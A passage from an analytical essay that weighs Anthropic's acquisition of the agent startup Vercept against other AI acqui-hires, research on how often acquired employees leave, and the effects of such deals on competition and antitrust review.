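Anthropic did not buy every company it considered. In August, *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) described negotiations over an Israeli startup whose software gets more work out of AI chips. The price would have been about 50% above Decart's valuation in May. Anthropic examined the company and then ended the talks, according to *Anthropic Walks Away From ₹52,800 Crore Deal To Acquire Decart AI* (Kanchwala), which cites Bloomberg and gives no reason. This is slight evidence that Anthropic saw something useful in the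 teams it did buy, but a company has much less reason to be careful with a purchase the size of Vercept than with one costing $6 billion.

### Closing the product is normal

Large technology companies typically discontinue the products of the small companies they buy, as happened with Vy. Gautier and Maitry (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Product Discontinuation*, examined purchases by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft from 2015 to 2021 and found that the buyers had discontinued most of the products. Bottan and Gautier (2025) extended the period to 2025 and found the same for AI products, which they take as a sign that buyers often want the technology and the staff.

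*Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, reports that 67% of 191 acquired companies no longer had a working website of their own. That figure includes companies that had only announced a closure and those whose sites redirect to the buyer. SOMO cautions that a missing website doesn't necessarily mean the buyer shut the company down, since the buyer may have built the product into one of its own.

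Such high closure rates are another reason not to infer Anthropic's motive from Vy's closure. Gautier points out in *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products* that a buyer may want a startup's product, users, technology or staff, and that these motives are especially hard to tell apart when the startup is young. Anthropic had a strong reason to keep Bun going, because its own coding tool depended on Bun, but it had no such reason to keep Vy.

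### Other teams that built agents

A week before Anthropic bought Vercept, OpenAI hired the creator of OpenClaw. Because OpenClaw is open source, anyone could keep running or developing it even after the hire, whereas Vy's users depended on Vercept's servers.

Amazon's deal with Adept, a startup that built agents to operate ordinary software, is a closer match. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and many of its staff, and licensed its technology without buying the company. Luan then led the Amazon laboratory that released Nova Act, an agent for web browsers, in March 2025. Heavybit's *The Acqui-Hire Is No Longer a Distress Sale*, an investor's survey of such deals, lists Adept as a normal acqui-hire and marks OpenClaw only with a shrug.

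Adept's staff took about nine months to release an agent at Amazon. According to Ehsani, Vercept's team shipped its first product at Anthropic in less than four weeks, but Anthropic already had most of the parts.

OpenAI also bought the maker of Sky in October 2025, before Sky's public release. Sky was a Mac assistant that could see what was on the screen and act in other programs. OpenAI later let its own agent work in the background on a Mac. Sky's developers had the right experience to build that feature, but that doesn't establish that they did.

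Meta hired Vercept co-founder Matt Deitke without buying the company, and Vy stayed available. Hiring one founder can therefore do less harm to a startup's customers than buying the whole company.

These cases show that a team can leave a startup and soon help a larger company release an agent, but not how often this works, because companies announce new products but seldom announce that an acquired team achieved nothing. Suppose 30 of 100 such deals succeed, and the public hears about 24 of the successes but only 7 of the 70 failures. Then 24 of the 31 known outcomes, or 77%, will be successes, although the true rate is 30%.

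Venture firms add to the problem because they have little reason to write about a team that broke up a year after its sale. Madrona's post about Vercept's sale to Anthropic and Statsig's sale to OpenAI, both companies it had backed, presented the sales as the result of "great early bets on the right people". Both sales may well have been good for everyone involved.

### How many acquired employees leave

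Studies of staff departures avoid much of this problem because they count people in failed deals too. *Organizational Mismatch* (Kim, 2020) uses US Census data on 3,700 high-tech startups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared about 230,000 of the startups' employees with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

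In the first year, 34% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap narrowed from about 22 percentage points to about 8 by the third year, as many of those who disliked their new employer had already left. The often-quoted figure of 33% in Somers's *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why* comes from an earlier version of Kim's research, so it isn't independent support.

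Kim's explanation is that ordinary hires choose their new employer, while founders and investors make that choice for most acquired employees. To test this, Kim measured how many of each company's former employees had moved to startups, and called it a mismatch when a startup scored higher than its buyer. Relative to ordinary hires, acquired employees with a mismatch were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year than those without one. A mismatch made almost no difference to ordinary hires, who presumably knew what the company was like when they joined.

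Dismissals probably don't explain most of the gap, though buyers might dismiss staff once they have the technology. The data don't distinguish people who quit from people who lost their jobs, but Kim included only those who had worked for the buyer for at least two quarters. Departures were also no higher at startups with patents, where a buyer would have had the most reason to keep the technology and dismiss the staff.

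Kim's main results can't be applied directly to Ehsani, Weihs and Girshick, because they exclude founders and the earliest employees. They are more relevant to the other Vercept staff who joined Anthropic. Suppose there were 12 of them. At Kim's rate for acquired employees, about four would leave in the first year, and the chance that all 12 would stay is

$$0.66^{12} \approx 0.7\%.$$

At the rate for ordinary hires, the chance of all 12 staying is $0.88^{12}$, or about 22%. So if Anthropic still had all 12, that would be good evidence that it was keeping the team better than most buyers do. That evidence would be slightly weaker than it looks from these figures, since colleagues often stay or leave together.

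Kim counts someone as gone in the first year only if they did no work for the buyer in the following calendar year. The comparable date for Vercept is the end of 2026, which is close. Anthropic hasn't published a count of departures.

Vercept's employees may be less likely to leave than Kim's findings suggest. The published version of Kim's study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, reports a smaller gap when the founders stay together, as Vercept's three remaining full-time founders did when they moved to Anthropic. Kim also defined a startup as a company less than ten years old, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, would still qualify. Someone who liked working at a startup might find it easier to adjust to Anthropic than to an old corporation, though Anthropic was already very large by 2026.

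Other evidence suggests that Vercept's staff could be harder to keep. In *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, Ng and Stuart (2022) used more than 30 million resumes to study purchases of venture-backed companies over two decades. They found that acquired employees left much faster than similar ordinary hires, and the gap was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees. Vercept's founders had long research careers, and other AI companies would be eager to hire them.

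Karim's *Acqui-hires* reports that buyers tend to keep a team together and give its founder a senior position when the team's knowledge could disrupt existing ways of doing things. Founders were more likely to leave early when the arrangement didn't suit the kind of knowledge the team had. Ehsani's post about what "her team" had shipped suggests that Anthropic kept at least some of the group together. However, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* also found that acquired employees stayed longer when the buyer kept their company separate, and Anthropic shut down Vercept's only product.

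Anthropic's shares probably gave the team a strong reason to stay for a while. According to Kim, employees in deals like this typically earn their new shares over three or four years. If an engineer received $1 million of shares in February, to be earned in four equal yearly parts, those shares would be worth about $3.5 million at the November offering price. Leaving on the first anniversary would forfeit three quarters of that, or about $2.6 million. Probably few of the buyers in Kim's data had shares that rose so fast.

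The same shares could later make it easier for employees to leave. Anthropic's stock had no public market before November, so they had little opportunity to sell it. Once they can sell, some will have enough money to start another company. Kim found that the best-paid acquired employees left at higher rates only from the second year onward, possibly because they were waiting for their first shares. The Vercept team may therefore be more likely to break up in 2027 or 2028 than in its first ten months.

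Even a few departures could matter, because Vercept had about 20 people in total, compared with an average of about 62 acquired employees per startup in Kim's sample, and much of its value lay with three of them. But if a researcher spends a year teaching colleagues how to train a model to operate software before leaving, Anthropic keeps much of that knowledge.

### Did the sale remove a rival?

*The Economic Impact of the DMA* (Affeldt, 2024) describes two opposing effects that economists have identified in such purchases. They can make large companies more powerful, which discourages new ones from entering the market. But the prospect of a sale can also encourage people to start companies, because they can make money without having to outcompete the large ones.

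Either effect could outweigh the other. Suppose a startup will cost its investors $60 million. It will be worth $1 billion if it succeeds on its own, or sell for $100 million if a large company buys it.

| | Chance of succeeding alone | Chance of a sale | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales allowed | 5% | 30% | $80 million |
| Sales banned | 5% | 0% | $50 million |
| Sales allowed, but large companies have become stronger | 2% | 30% | $50 million |

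Investors would fund the startup only if it could be sold, so banning sales would stop it from being founded. Letting large companies buy so many teams that independent startups rarely succeed would also stop it. The disagreement over these deals is largely about whether they do more to encourage new startups or to prevent them.

The best argument against the Vercept sale is that users lost an independent product. Vy relied on other companies' models but was not tied to one supplier, so in principle Vercept could have switched to whichever model was best or cheapest. Anthropic has no similar incentive to send its customers to a competitor's model. If large AI companies buy every promising agent startup, customers may be left with a few companies that each want to sell them a complete package.

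Companies have bought rivals to get rid of them before. Affeldt and Kesler (2021), in *Competitors' Reactions to Big Tech Acquisitions*, cite evidence that established drug companies bought smaller ones and shut them down. They add that digital markets differ in the number of new entrants, the cost of developing a product and how unpredictable the results are. Another startup can build a desktop agent in months, while a drug may take a decade to replace.

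Vercept doesn't fit the drug-company pattern well. Anthropic had more to fear from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft than from a small startup, and buying Vercept eliminated none of those competitors. Anthropic also put the team to work on the same problem instead of abandoning it. Small developers such as H Company also remained competitive, at least for a while.

The best argument for the sale is that it gave a small team resources it couldn't have obtained alone. At Anthropic, Vercept's researchers have far more computing power and can work on the main model instead of renting one, and their improvements can reach many more people. Engine and Startup Genome (2022) accept that governments should block anticompetitive deals but warn that blocking harmless ones would make it harder for founders to sell. That position is predictable from groups that advocate for startups, but the first two rows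 of the table show why it can be correct.

A full purchase also has an advantage over the kind of deal Amazon made with Adept, which critics call a "reverse acquihire". The Federation of American Scientists argues that such deals can leave ordinary employees with less money to start their own companies and make returns less predictable for venture investors. Fast AI Startup Jobs' *The Acqui-Hire Map* (2026) describes these deals as a way around antitrust review and estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta spent more than $20 billion on them in under two years, though this total is only a rough guide because it comes from a jobs website. Anthropic bought Vercept outright, and even Etzioni made a profit.

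Regulators can examine deals in which a company hires a team without buying its employer. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot startup, counted as a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of serious harm to competition. Anthropic's acquisition of Vercept probably reduced competition even less.

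American antitrust agencies may never have received formal notice of the Vercept purchase. Companies generally have to report a purchase in advance only if its value exceeds a threshold, a little over $130 million in early 2026, and Vercept's price could easily have been lower. Even a full review would probably have found little reason to block this sale on its own. The stronger concern is that many small purchases could together reduce competition, which a regulator that examines only large ones would miss.
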